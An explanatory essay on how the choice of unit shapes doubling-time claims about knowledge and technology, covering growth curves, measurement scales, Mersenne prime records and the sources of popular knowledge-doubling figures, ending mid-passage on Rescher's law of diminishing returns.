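# Measuring technological progress in doublings: how the choice of unit shapes forecasts of accelerating change

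## What it means to say that knowledge has doubled

Measuring progress in doublings means choosing a quantity to stand for knowledge or technology and stating how long it takes to double. The best-known example is Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the speed and capacity of computers double about every 18 months. *Knowledge Doubling Time & Singularity?* (Mann, 2002) collects bolder claims about knowledge as a whole, including one that scientific information doubles every 20 months and another that human knowledge doubles every five years. Futurists extend such curves forward. Ray Kurzweil, one of the most widely read, expects technical change to become a rupture in human history around 2045, an event he calls the Singularity.

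A claim that something has doubled means little unless it specifies what was counted and on what scale. Scientific papers, calculations per dollar, economic output and AI test scores have widely different doubling times. Even a single event can yield several doubling times, depending on what is counted. In November 2001 a volunteer found a new largest known prime number, and the pace of that discovery can be expressed as one doubling every 12 seconds, every 2.6 years or every 66 years.

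### Doubling time and the shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage per unit of time, as a bank balance does at fixed interest. Write x₀ for its starting value and r for its continuous growth rate, the rate at which it would grow if the interest compounded at every instant. After a time t the quantity is x₀e^(rt). It has doubled when e^(rt) = 2, so the doubling time is

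T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten notes that a balance earning 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23. Whether growth compounds yearly or continuously hardly matters at such low rates, but it does at high ones. Moore's law, with a doubling time of 18 months, corresponds to a continuous rate of 46% a year but a yearly increase of 59%.

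In practice a forecaster usually starts from two observations, x₁ at time t₁ and x₂ at time t₂, and works out

T = (t₂ − t₁) × ln 2 / ln(x₂ / x₁)

Any two values of a rising quantity give a doubling time, but every pair gives the same one only if the growth is exponential. Anyone who quotes "the" doubling time of something is therefore assuming exponential growth.

Growth can also be logistic or hyperbolic. Logistic growth starts like an exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Equations in which technology speeds up its own improvement can produce hyperbolic growth. The table follows three quantities that start at 1. The exponential one doubles every 10 years. The hyperbolic one, 40/(40 − t), takes 20 years to double the first time, 10 the second and 5 the third. The logistic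 one starts with nearly the same growth rate as the exponential one but has a ceiling of 16.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 8 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 35 | 11.3 | 8 | 6.9 |
| 39 | 14.9 | 40 | 8.0 |
| 40 | 16 | infinite | 8.3 |
| 60 | 64 | none | 13.0 |
| 80 | 256 | none | 15.1 |

At year 10 the exponential and the logistic differ by about 6%, which ordinary measurement error could hide. By year 80 they differ by a factor of 17. Kevin Kenny, commenting under Felten's post, wrote that many natural processes that look exponential are in fact logistic, and that hardly anyone can tell where the bend will come until it is close. The hyperbolic quantity is easy to underestimate, because at year 30 it is still the smallest of the three, but by year 40 it has no finite value.

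### Scales on which "twice" has a meaning

The formula for doubling time divides one value by another, but not every set of numbers can be meaningfully divided. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) supplied the standard vocabulary for this distinction, sorting scales by how their numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

The numbers on an ordinal scale show only order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, and squaring every value would lose no information, because harder minerals would still have higher numbers. An interval scale also has equal steps, so one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but its zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as length, mass or temperature in kelvins, has both equal steps and a true zero. The only change that preserves all its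 information is a change of unit, such as from inches to centimetres.

Temperature shows why doubling needs a ratio scale. When a liquid warms from 30 to 60 degrees Celsius, its temperature doubles in Celsius, but rises 63% in Fahrenheit (from 86 to 140 degrees) and 10% in kelvins (from 303 to 333). Only the last percentage is a fact about the liquid; the other two depend on the zero points chosen for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Stevens turned this into a test for any measure. If one can add a constant to every value and the numbers still serve their purpose, the scale is not a ratio scale. If one can square or cube the values and they still serve their purpose, it is not even an interval scale.

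Stevens's classification met with general approval, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, though physicists such as Norman Campbell denied that ranking alone counted as measurement. Stevens was more tolerant, allowing that psychologists often treat ordinal scores as if the steps were equal and often get useful results that way. But he advised caution about conclusions drawn from rank order alone, and his rules do not permit saying that one ordinal score is twice another.

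Stevens noted that counting gives a ratio scale, the most basic one. The number of papers, patents or transistors can therefore meaningfully double, which is why doubling claims so often look sound. The problem arises when the count has to stand for something else. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, distinguishes the measurement from the quantity it measures and from what one cares about. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right has 50% more correct answers than one who gets four, but this doesn't show that the first is 50% better at mathematics. The score does support the claim that the first pupil is probably better, because a loose link between test and ability is enough to preserve order, whereas preserving ratios requires a link that is almost a law.

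A measurement can sometimes show that one quantity is twice another. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because distance and time all but define speed. Running speed also helps a footballer, but, as Lewis points out, skill at football does not rise in proportion to it. Knowledge is more like skill at football than sprinting speed. People can often agree that knowledge in a field has grown, but it takes a further argument to show that any count of the field's products doubles when its knowledge does.

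### What a logarithm changes

The exponential column of the table runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 at ten-year steps, and the base-2 logarithms of those values are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Plotting the logarithms turns the upward curve into a straight line without losing information, since raising 2 to each logarithm gives back the original value. In general, if x = x₀e^(rt), then ln x = ln x₀ + rt, a line whose slope is the growth rate r. Charts of technological progress therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which constant percentage growth appears as a straight line, faster-than-exponential growth bends up, and a logistic curve bends down.

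Problems start when someone treats the height of the line as the amount of progress. If computer speed doubles every decade, growth accelerates when counted in calculations per second but is steady when counted in doublings, at one per decade. The number of doublings itself takes longer each time to double, with 10 years to go from 1 to 2 and 20 years to go from 2 to 4. People who use these different units agree on the speed of every computer ever built, so a speed test cannot settle their disagreement about how much better a computer is when it is twice as fast.

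There are reasons to prefer the logarithm in some cases. Kenny's comment contrasts a clerk who takes about a minute over each ledger entry with a punched-card machine that performs 100 operations a second. That gain was enormous, but adding the same 100 operations a second to a machine that performs billions would make no noticeable difference. Gustav Fechner used a similar idea in the 1860s, when he concluded that the intensity of a sensation rises linearly with the logarithm of the stimulus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he first had to assume that every just-noticeable difference is an equal amount of sensation. The logarithm followed from that assumption, which his critics disputed for nearly a century.

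### The largest known prime

In *doubling time and singularity*, Spike Jones (2001) proposed measuring the growth of knowledge by the largest known prime number, using a list of records that goes back to 1588. He was writing in December 2001 to the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts of future technology debated the singularity, and he admitted that nobody was sure what a doubling of knowledge meant. He calculated how many seconds the record had taken to double between one discovery and the next. This doubling time fell from 600 seconds in 1994 to around 11 or 12 by the turn of the century. Jones called that "wonderfully short" but said he did not know what it had to do with the singularity, if anything.

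Nearly all primes that have held the record for largest known prime are Mersenne primes, which have the form 2^p − 1. A number of this form doubles each time p rises by one. On 1 June 1999 the largest known prime was 2^6,972,593 − 1. On 14 November 2001, 897 days later, 2^13,466,917 − 1 replaced it. The exponent had risen by 6,494,324, so the record had doubled that many times in 77,500,800 seconds, or once every 11.9 seconds on average.

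The primes can also be measured by their number of digits. The 1999 prime has 2,098,960 digits and the 2001 prime has 4,053,946, a ratio of 1.93. The formula for two observations gives a doubling time of 897 × ln 2 / ln 1.93, or about 945 days (2.6 years). Writing the primes in binary would not change this, because a different base multiplies both digit counts by the same factor. The number of digits is in effect the logarithm of the number, so the size of the primes and their digit counts are two scales for the same series of discoveries. The table compares the two scales. The figures in the middle column down to 2001 are Jones's, and the others are calculated from the dates and exponents listed by the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), a volunteer project.

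| Interval between records | Time for the number to double | Time for its digit count to double |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 1996 – Aug 1997 | 16 seconds | 0.7 years |
| Aug 1997 – Jan 1998 | 300 seconds | 20 years |
| Jan 1998 – Jun 1999 | 10.7 seconds | 1.1 years |
| Jun 1999 – Nov 2001 | 11.9 seconds | 2.6 years |
| Dec 2018 – Oct 2024 | 3.4 seconds | 8.1 years |

As Jones saw, the record barely moved in the second row only because two Mersenne primes happen to lie close together. The last two rows matter more. By 2024, progress had become more than three times as fast measured by the number itself, but a third as fast measured by its digit count. Both statements are correct. Searchers added about 0.8 million digits a year in the earlier interval and 2.8 million a year in the later one. The number's doubling time depends only on that yearly addition, while the digit count's doubling time depends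 on the addition as a percentage of the record, which had grown sixfold.

The writer Damien Broderick had described a logarithmic plot of record primes as a remarkably straight line in his book *The Spike*. After reading Jones's message, he asked in *Re: doubling time and singularity* whether growth was now "even faster than exponential" (Broderick, 2001). The answer depends on whether growth is measured in the primes themselves or in their digit counts. A straight line on a plot of the primes' logarithms would mean that the digit count grows by equal amounts in equal times. Mathematicians who track the records prefer to plot the logarithm of the digit count. If that plot is straight, the digit count grows by equal percentages, and the primes themselves grow faster than any exponential.

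Neither column may measure what mathematicians had learned, and the size of the number is the worse candidate. One extra digit makes a prime about ten times as large, but nobody learns ten times as much from it. Progress can also be measured by counting discoveries. The 2001 find raised the number of known Mersenne primes from 38 to 39, and at that growth rate the total would take 66 years to double. This count is closer to the ordinary meaning of learning something, though it gives a prime with four million digits the same weight as the number 7.

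The digit count is easier to defend as a gauge of applied technique, meaning what people can do with what they know. Reason (2001), in *RE: doubling time and singularity*, asked on the list what the discoveries measured, and suspected a mixture of computing power, networking and the ability of groups to organise themselves. The announcement of the 2001 record supports this. GIMPS (2001) credited 130,000 volunteers, 13,000 years of otherwise idle computer time and a fast multiplication method by the mathematician Richard Crandall. New mathematics sometimes contributes to the records too. Caldwell, in *The Largest Known prime by Year*, lists a 13-digit record found by trial division in 1867 and a 39-digit one found in 1876, after Édouard Lucas had devised a better test. The later record stood for 75 years, until mechanical and then electronic calculators arrived. The digit count therefore reflects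 real capability, but it mixes ideas with hardware and enthusiasm in proportions that change.

The record can also stand still while knowledge of primes grows. The October 2024 prime was still the largest known in July 2026, according to PrimePages' *The Largest Known Primes*. In the following months, mathematicians and AI companies learned a great deal about primes without adding a digit to the record. Infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes are known to lie within some fixed distance of each other, and mathematicians aim to bring the proven distance down to 2. Julia Stadlmann, working without AI, lowered it from 246 to 240. AI companies then lowered it to 212 and 186, by the tally of theHigherGeometer (2026), a poster on the social network Mathstodon. Mackenzie (2026) tells the story in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*. In November, a proof appeared of the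 Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about how primes are distributed. It was made with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, and leading mathematicians say that it is correct, according to International Business Times' *Claude May Have Solved A 167-Year Math Mystery* (2026).

### From a doubling time to a date

Jones's joke about the singularity plays on two senses of the word. In mathematics, a singularity of a growth formula is a date at which the formula reaches infinity, like year 40 in the hyperbolic column above. Forecasters use the word more loosely for a point at which technological change becomes too fast to follow, whatever the shape of the growth curve. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularized the looser sense, and the two have been easy to confuse ever since.

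Felten doubts that a mathematical singularity will ever occur, because almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially for long, and even such growth need not reach infinity. For example, if the digit count of the primes doubled every few years forever, the doubling time of the primes themselves would shrink towards zero, but they would still be finite on every date. A shrinking doubling time therefore does not prove a mathematical singularity. Paul Christiano objected to Felten's first point in a comment, noting that the growth rate of the human population had once risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, which cut the doubling time from about 69,000 years to 69. Christiano did not expect growth rates to climb indefinitely, but he thought most people would call a large enough further rise a singularity anyway, which is the forecasting sense of the word.

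Most arguments that predict when knowledge or technique will cross some threshold have the same form. A quantity taken to represent knowledge or technique doubles every T years, so if it keeps doubling at that rate, it will grow from its present value X to the threshold Y in T × log₂(Y/X) years. The argument can fail because the quantity is a poor measure of knowledge or technique, because doubling the quantity doesn't mean doubling what it represents, or because the growth doesn't continue at the same rate.

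The measure fails if it doubles when knowledge has not. In a February 2002 exchange about knowledge-doubling figures, Yudkowsky (2002) objected in *Re: Knowledge Doubling Time & Singularity?* that the number of papers published need not measure the amount learned. Sandberg (2002) replied under the same title that it would do so only if the average knowledge in a paper stayed constant and changes in the economics and organisation of science did not affect the count.

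Failures of scale are harder to see, because converting a curve and its threshold to another scale doesn't change the date when they cross. The choice of scale does change what it means for a trend to continue. Caldwell asks when someone will find a prime with a billion digits. The record prime in October 2024 had 41 million. If the digit count keeps doubling every 8.1 years, as it did over the preceding six years, someone will find the billion-digit prime in 2062. If the value of the record prime keeps doubling every 3.4 seconds, its pace over the same period, that will happen around 2370. Both forecasts assume exponential growth with a constant doubling time, and both fit the last two records exactly.

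Even on a well-chosen scale, the doubling time may change. If the digit count were to double every 2.6 years from 2024 onwards, as it did in 1999–2001, the billion-digit prime would be due in 2036. Short extrapolations of the record have sometimes been accurate. According to Broderick, Jones gave nearly 80% odds in 2000 that a three-million-digit prime would turn up by November 2001, and one with four million digits appeared just in time. Caldwell's early forecasts were also reasonable, but a later one was so far off that he stopped predicting dates. He now advises forecasters to consider how many people are searching and how much computing they contribute, as well as past records.

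## Tracing a knowledge-doubling figure to what was counted

Knowledge-doubling figures usually come without a source. When Mann posted his collection of them to the Extropians list in February 2002, Sandberg wondered where the numbers came from. They reminded him of dramatic statistics about crime or rainforest clearance, which people repeat to support a popular position and nobody checks. With some digging, it is possible to trace much of the history of the best-known doubling figures. Some of them go back to counts of scientific journals, chemical elements or computer storage, while others have no count behind them.

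### The series that starts in AD 1

The most ambitious figure covers nearly two thousand years. In *Conquest of Death* (1979), the science writer Alvin Silverstein asked readers to assume that humanity had one arbitrary unit of scientific and technological knowledge in AD 1, then gave the dates by which the stock had doubled. The blogger Overweening Generalist quotes the passage in *Robert Anton Wilson's "Jumping Jesus Phenomenon"* (2016) and identifies Silverstein's source as Georges Anderla's *Information in 1985* (1973), a study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The full series follows, with its later steps taken from a retelling by the novelist Robert Anton Wilson.

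| Year | Units of knowledge | Years taken to double |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 1 | – |
| 1500 | 2 | 1,500 |
| 1750 | 4 | 250 |
| 1900 | 8 | 150 |
| 1950 | 16 | 50 |
| 1960 | 32 | 10 |
| 1967 | 64 | 7 |
| 1973 | 128 | 6 |

Anderla, a professor at the University of Paris, estimated how much scientific and technical information the world would produce and need by 1985. Marchesi (1977) summarised his report for a Brazilian journal in *Georges Anderla e a informação em 1985*. The summary includes many counts, but no units of knowledge and no figure from before the mid-eighteenth century.

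The counts also don't match the series. The number of scientific journals in the world grew from 10 in about 1750 to 100 in 1800, 1,000 in 1850 and about 10,000 in 1900. That is ten doublings, but the series has one for the same period. The number of scientists rose from 100,000 in 1900 to a million in 1950, which is more than three doublings, and the series again has one.

Anderla found that the output of scientific and technical documents grew by 10.6% a year between 1957 and 1971. At that rate, output doubles every 6.9 years, which is close to the seven and six years at the end of the table, so those recent values may well come from counting documents. There were no scientific journals in AD 1 or 1500, so the values for those years cannot come from such a count. They look like guesses, and neither Silverstein's passage nor Marchesi's summary explains them.

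Wilson probably found the series in Silverstein's book. He named its unit the "jesus", after the most famous person alive around AD 1, because physicists name units after scientists. In *Cosmic Trigger Volume II* he wrote that "information" had doubled, a broader term than Silverstein's "scientific and technological knowledge". He also extended the series in both directions. In the translation given in *google no me entiende* (2012), he reckoned that the first jesus took 40,000 to 100,000 years to accumulate, and put 256 jesuses at about 1978–79 and 512 at 1982. Anderla himself expected output to grow by a constant 11% a year until 1985, which would have put the 512th jesus in 1986.

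Mann's collection includes a claim, from a text on veterinary medicine, that scientific information doubles every 20 months. The text adds that scientists write 6,000 to 7,000 articles a day, which is Anderla's actual count for 1970, given without his name. If the literature had doubled every 20 months, daily output would have risen 64-fold by 1980.

### Buckminster Fuller's curve

The American inventor Buckminster Fuller is credited with a different history of knowledge. David Russell Schilling's 2013 Industry Tap article, *Knowledge Doubling Curve*, gives the usual version, in which Fuller noticed that knowledge doubled about every century until 1900 and every 25 years by the end of the Second World War. Schilling added that "today" the average was 13 months. *23 Trends for 2023* (Carroll, 2022) gives 13 months as Fuller's own figure for 1982.

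A poster in *Knowledge doubling*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, applied the supposed 1980s pace of one doubling a year to the 43 years since 1982. At that rate, knowledge would have grown almost nine-trillion-fold. The poster put the world's computer storage at about 150 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Even if knowledge filled all of it, everything known in 1982 would have fit in about 17 gigabytes, or one rack of old computer tapes.

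Another poster in the thread quoted a passage that credits Fuller's *Critical Path* with the AD 1 series, with the same dates. So two incompatible histories are now attributed to Fuller, one of which matches the series Silverstein took from Anderla.

In *Critical Path* (1981), Fuller charted the isolation of chemical elements. He wanted to know whether scientific events occur at a regular rate, and he chose the elements because they form a single numbered family whose members nobody can confuse. People already knew nine of them when records began. Arsenic became the tenth in 1250, antimony followed 200 years later and phosphorus in 1670, and by 1969 the count had reached 103. Fuller described the overall curve as accelerating, with slowdowns that he blamed on wars. The book's index lists the chart as the "Pure Science Acceleration Chart". The index entry for "knowledge" refers only to other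 headings and gives no page number for a doubling curve.

The element chart cannot be the source of the 13-month figure. Its count rises from 9 elements to 103 over more than seven centuries, which is three and a half doublings. To double the count in 13 months around 1981, chemists would have had to isolate about a hundred new elements. Orange Pill Wiki's *Knowledge Doubling Curve* describes a more suitable method, stating that Fuller tracked patent filings, scientific publications and technical capabilities, but his account of the chart mentions neither patents nor publications.

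Fuller did measure technical capability in the same passage, by the time needed to travel round the world. A wooden sailing ship took two years, a steel steamship two months, an aluminium aeroplane two weeks and a rocket capsule little more than an hour. The gaps between these inventions had also shrunk, from 350 years to 75 and then 35. He inferred that by 1985 it should be possible to send people round the globe by radio, or by some equally unexpected means.

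### Every 12 hours

Schilling's article also contains the most extreme popular figure, that the "internet of things" (everyday devices connected to the internet) would lead to knowledge doubling every 12 hours. He attributed the claim to IBM but named no IBM document. The next year, the futurist Leonhard reposted the text in *Knowledge Doubling Every 12 Months, Soon to be Every 12 Hours*, calling it "pretty amazing stats".

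The figure likely comes from IBM's *The toxic terabyte* (2006), a paper promoting the company's data-storage services. IBM projected that in four years' time "the world's information base will be doubling in size every 11 hours", and the next sentence shows that "information base" means the global stock of digital data. IBM gave no source or calculation. It presented the growth as a problem rather than an advance in learning, and complained that companies were hoarding emails, duplicate attachments and other files of no lasting value until nobody could find what they needed.

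By November 2011, "information base" had become "knowledge" in the title of a blog post, *Knowledge Doubling Every 11 Hours* (Dikian, 2011). The text of the post cited the IBM paper by name and correctly wrote "information base", but it left out the target year, 2010, which had already passed. *Marc My Words*, a Learning Guild column for corporate trainers, later moved the date to 2020.

| Source | What doubles | How often | When | Credited to |
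|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2006 | stored digital data | 11 hours | by 2010 | nobody |
| Dikian, 2011 | "information base"; "knowledge" in the title | 11 hours | no date | IBM |
| Industry Tap, 2013 | knowledge | 12 hours | no date | IBM |
| Learning Guild | knowledge | 11 to 12 hours | by 2020 | IBM |
| Carroll, 2022 | human knowledge | 12 hours | already | Ray Kurzweil |

The link between the second and third rows is an inference. Schilling did not cite Dikian, and the internet of things does not appear in IBM's paper. But the company is the same in both rows, the numbers are nearly the same, and the "11 to 12 hours" in the Learning Guild column looks like an attempt to reconcile the two versions. The 12-hour claim is therefore very probably about disk space.

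The 11-hour prediction was also wrong about disk space. In June 2011 the storage company EMC (2011) announced an industry study that found the world's information more than doubling every two years, which is about 1,600 times as long as 11 hours. A later IBM paper gave 18 to 36 months. The video *Shift Happens*, which BuildingGreen's *We are living in exponential times* (2008) quotes, predicted instead that technical information would double every 72 hours in 2010.

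Arithmetic alone would have ruled out the 11-hour figure. After 122 days, a stock of data that began as a single bit and doubled every 11 hours would contain more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80). Someone in the Straight Dope thread correctly objected that a unit of information need not take up a whole atom, but storing a billion bits on every atom would postpone the limit by only two weeks.

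### Whether a rough index can still show acceleration

Someone might accept all this and still believe that knowledge is growing faster than it used to. Steve Davies (2002) took a similar position in the exchange. He wrote that "knowledge" covers several things that are probably not comparable, and that no unit exists for adding them up. But he thought that people in most fields clearly knew more, and knew it better, than 20 years before.

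Yudkowsky found a way to test a doubling claim without choosing a unit of knowledge. According to one of Mann's quotations, medical knowledge doubles every four years, so the next four years would add as much as all of human history had. At that rate, about four-fifths of all medical knowledge would have dated from the previous nine years. Yudkowsky could think of no medical discovery from roughly that period as dramatic as the smallpox vaccine, Pasteur's refutation of spontaneous generation or the synthesis of uric acid (he probably meant urea).

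His test relies on one person's memory and on how dramatic a discovery seems, which favours old discoveries because people have had time to learn their importance. A thousand modest findings about drug doses might together add more knowledge than a single famous experiment. Still, the claim was so large that even a crude test could show it was implausible.

A defender of the AD 1 series can fairly reply that it was only meant as a rough index, and that a rough index can show a change of pace. The arbitrary unit does not matter, because changing it leaves every doubling time the same. Large errors in the early values need not matter either. Knowledge could have grown at the same pace before 1500 as between 1500 and 1750 only if the estimates of the stock were very badly wrong. If the later values are right, a constant doubling time of 250 years would mean that the figure for AD 1 was 32 times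 too high.

The finer detail is much more sensitive to dating errors. If the doubling dated to 1750 had come in 1700, knowledge would have doubled every 200 years from 1500 to 1900, with no acceleration. Nobody can date a doubling of all knowledge to within 50 years. Moving the 1967 doubling back by six months makes the last two intervals in the table equal.

A more serious problem is that part of the acceleration may come from a change of method, if the early values are guesses and the late ones are counts. The doubling time in the series falls from 150 years between 1750 and 1900 to seven years by the 1960s, a speed-up by a factor of more than twenty. But the journals in Anderla's report doubled steadily every 15 years throughout the earlier period. Compared with his 6.9 years for documents, that gives a speed-up by a factor of about two, and even this is rough because journals and documents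 are different things.

The conclusion may also have shaped the guesses. Anyone who already believes that knowledge grew slowly in antiquity will put the early doublings far apart, so the resulting curve is not independent evidence for that belief. The rough-index defence works better when someone has counted the same thing throughout. Fuller's count of elements meets that condition, though it covers only one part of chemistry. Davies suggested another such index, a fixed list of questions for each discipline, like the problems David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900. One could then see how many of the questions scholars could answer at different dates, and how confidently.

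### Questions to put to a doubling figure

Mann's collection includes a forecast that knowledge would double every 73 days by 2020. People still repeat it, and readers can test it with the same few questions that expose the 12-hour claim.

- Who counted, and what did they count? Mann's source credits a 1992 conference on teacher education and mentions no count. Its first three intervals, 1750–1900, 1900–1950 and 1950–1960, are those of the AD 1 series.
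- Do later versions describe the same thing? In *Knowledge sharing among academics from Egyptian medical schools during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the 73 days apply to medical knowledge alone, after doubling times of 50 years in 1950, 7 in 1980 and 3.5 in 2010. *The augmented physician* (2026) gives those three earlier figures for the volume of indexed medical literature.
- Is the figure an observation or a forecast, and has its date passed? The Egyptian paper, written after the pandemic began, still has the 73 days as something "expected" in 2020.
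- What would a year at that rate look like? Five doublings would turn a library of one million medical papers into one of 32 million between January and December.
- Did the early values come from the same kind of count as the late ones? A doubling time of 50 years for medical literature in 1950 sits oddly with the 10 to 15 years that Anderla reported as the accepted figure for scientific information in general.
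- If the count is right, does it measure what the reader cares about? *The augmented physician* separates the volume of publications from validated clinical knowledge, and notes that the basic approach to common conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure stays stable for long periods of a doctor's career.

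## Counting publications, concepts and important results

Some doubling figures rest on careful counts. Librarians and historians of science have counted books, journals and papers since the 1940s, and later researchers have tried to measure the ideas in them. Both groups describe their methods, so readers can usually work out why their results differ so widely.

### Books, journals and papers

Fremont Rider, the librarian of Wesleyan University, measured the growth of American academic libraries up to 1938. Ten men's colleges had doubled their holdings every 22 years on average, ten universities founded before 1849 every 16 years, and ten younger universities every 9.5 years. Rider made 16 years his general rule and projected it forward. At that pace, Yale's 2.7 million volumes would grow to 200 million within a century and fill 6,000 miles of shelves, according to Time's *Book on a Card*.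 In *The Future of the Research Library* (1944), Rider treated this growth as a problem of storage and cost. He hoped to solve it by printing each book in miniature on the back of its catalogue card.

Rider's rule failed within a generation. Leach, in *The Growth Rates of Major Academic Libraries* (1976), compared Rider's projections for 11 libraries with their actual holdings in 1970, and nine had fallen short. Harvard had 8.3 million volumes instead of the projected 15.8 million, and Yale had 5.6 million instead of 11 million. Both had doubled only about every 30 years since 1938. Large libraries generally grew more slowly than small ones, and Leach put the turning point at about three million volumes. But Toronto's library grew by more than 7% a year from 1963 to 1974, after the Ontario government decided to improve graduate education there. A library's size therefore depends on its budget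 as well as on how much there is to buy. Rider told an early critic that even a doubling time of 30 or 40 years would cause staggering problems. That fairly defends his warning about shelf space, but it doesn't make 16 years a good estimate of how fast scholarship grows.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price counted journals and papers instead. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), quoted in Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth*, he wrote that the number of journals "tends to double within a period of 10 to 15 years". He thought this had been true since the early eighteenth century, and the journal counts in Anderla's report follow the same trend. Price predicted that growth would eventually level off, following a logistic curve. In 1951 he had reported that papers on a specialised subject doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 until about 1880, when their growth became linear. According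 to the foreword to *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the eventual levelling off deserves more attention than the exponential growth before it.

According to Digital Scholarship's *The Price of Big Science*, Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim found that the literature as a whole was still growing exponentially, although Price had predicted that it would level off. Its growth rate is less certain. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) counted 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 in the Web of Science, a selective database of scholarly literature. Annual output grew by 2.96% a year, a doubling time of 23.7 years. Because the database covers early science poorly, they also counted the 756 million references in these publications by the date of the cited work. By this count, the doubling time was 156 years until about 1750, 30 years until the 1920s, and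 8.9 years from then until 2000.

The two recent figures, 23.7 and 8.9 years, come from the same authors and the same database. Counting references exaggerates growth because scientists lose interest in older work, so a typical paper from 1930 appears in fewer modern reference lists than one from 1990. Counting publications also has problems, because the Web of Science covers only part of the literature, and that part changes. Bornmann and Mutz cite a study in which the number of articles in the database rose by 34% between 2000 and 2008, but by only 17% after removing the effect of adding journals that already existed. These increases imply doubling times of 19 and 35 years.

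*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combines the Web of Science with three other databases, one going back to the seventeenth century. It finds that publications grew by an average of 4.10% a year, doubling every 17.3 years, and by 5.08% a year since 1952, doubling every 14.0 years. It attributes the difference from the earlier estimate of 2.96% to its longer study period. But growth since 1952 was faster than the long-run average, so including earlier centuries lowers the paper's estimate.

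A better explanation is that the earlier study used the number of papers that appeared each year, while the later one used the running total of all papers to date. The total grows at the same rate as annual output if that rate has always been constant, but when growth in annual output slows, growth in the total takes decades to slow to the same rate. If annual output grew at a continuous rate of 5% until 1980 and 3% afterwards, it would double every 23 years between 1980 and 2012, but the running total would double every 17 years on average. The wider coverage of the newer databases, which include many more books and chapters, may account for some of the remaining gap.

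Bornmann and colleagues also tested Price's prediction. A single exponential curve fitted the whole literature better than a single logistic one, though the logistic did slightly better for the physical and technical sciences. A series of exponentials with different rates fitted far better than either. The doubling time was 24.5 years until the early nineteenth century, 12.6 years during the Industrial Revolution and 18.7 years from 1881 to 1952, and is now 14.0 years. Growth could still level off, because Bornmann and colleagues did not fit a logistic curve to the latest phase alone, and a slowdown shows up late in a running total.

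| Count | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Volumes in older American universities (Leach, from Rider's data) | 1831–1938 | 16 years |
| Volumes at Harvard (calculated from Leach) | 1938–1970 | 30 years |
| Journals (Price, quoted by Pendlebury) | early 1700s to early 1960s | 10–15 years |
| Publications per year (Bornmann and Mutz) | 1980–2012 | 23.7 years |
| Cited works, by date of the work (Bornmann and Mutz) | 1926–2000 | 8.9 years |
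| All publications to date (Bornmann and colleagues) | 1952–2018 | 14.0 years |

Forecasters can pick whichever figure suits their argument. The Foresight Institute essay *Singularity, part 2* starts from the claim that the number of scientific papers has doubled every 15 years since the 1700s, and notes that the mature industrial economy later came to double at about the same pace. Computing now doubles roughly every year, so the essay suggests that the economy might one day do so too. It calls this "a shot in the dark", and the match between papers and the industrial economy depends on which count is used. Bornmann and colleagues found a doubling time of 24.5 years for most of the eighteenth century, and counts of cited references give an even longer one.

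### Concepts in titles

The same number of papers can cover many topics or only a few. In *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, Milojević (2015) sought to measure the breadth of science separately from its volume. She took the titles of 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, removed general words such as "study" and "effect", and treated each remaining phrase of up to three words as a concept. She then counted the distinct phrases in batches of 10,000 phrases, each drawn from about 3,000 articles. Since the batches are the same size, an increase in publications does not by itself raise the count.

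In recent decades the number of papers has doubled every 12 years in astronomy, 16 in physics and 19 in biomedicine. Over the full period, output rose a hundredfold to a thousandfold, while the number of different concepts in a batch of papers rose only a few times over, roughly linearly. During the Second World War the output of American physics journals fell to a fifth of its earlier level, but the range of topics did not shrink. In the 1970s that range grew at its fastest while output stood still. The concept count is sensitive to small changes. Milojević traced a 1963 spike in astronomy to 46 medical articles from the *Lancet* that a database had wrongly assigned to the *Astrophysical Journal*.

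But a batch of 10,000 phrases cannot contain more than 10,000 different ones, so the count could not keep growing exponentially even if the number of concepts did. If a field had 5,000 equally common concepts, a batch would contain about 4,300 of them. If it had 80,000, a batch would contain about 9,400, so the count would little more than double while the number of concepts doubled four times. In real fields some concepts are much more common than others, and Milojević found that larger batches gave similar trends, which suggests that the ceiling did not badly distort her results.

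Her measure still describes how varied the literature is at a given time, rather than how many concepts science has accumulated, and she did not equate it with knowledge. The measure also gives every phrase the same weight, which *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) tries to correct by weighting concepts by how new and informative they are.

### Rescher's law of diminishing returns

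The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed that knowledge grows only as the logarithm of the available information. When information grows exponentially, knowledge then grows linearly, as Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* explains. A review of Rescher's book *Epistemetrics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out his reasoning. The significance of a new piece of information depends on how much it adds relative to what people already have. If I is the volume of information, K is knowledge and c is a constant, then a small addition dI raises knowledge by

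dK = c × dI / I, which gives K = c ln I + a constant

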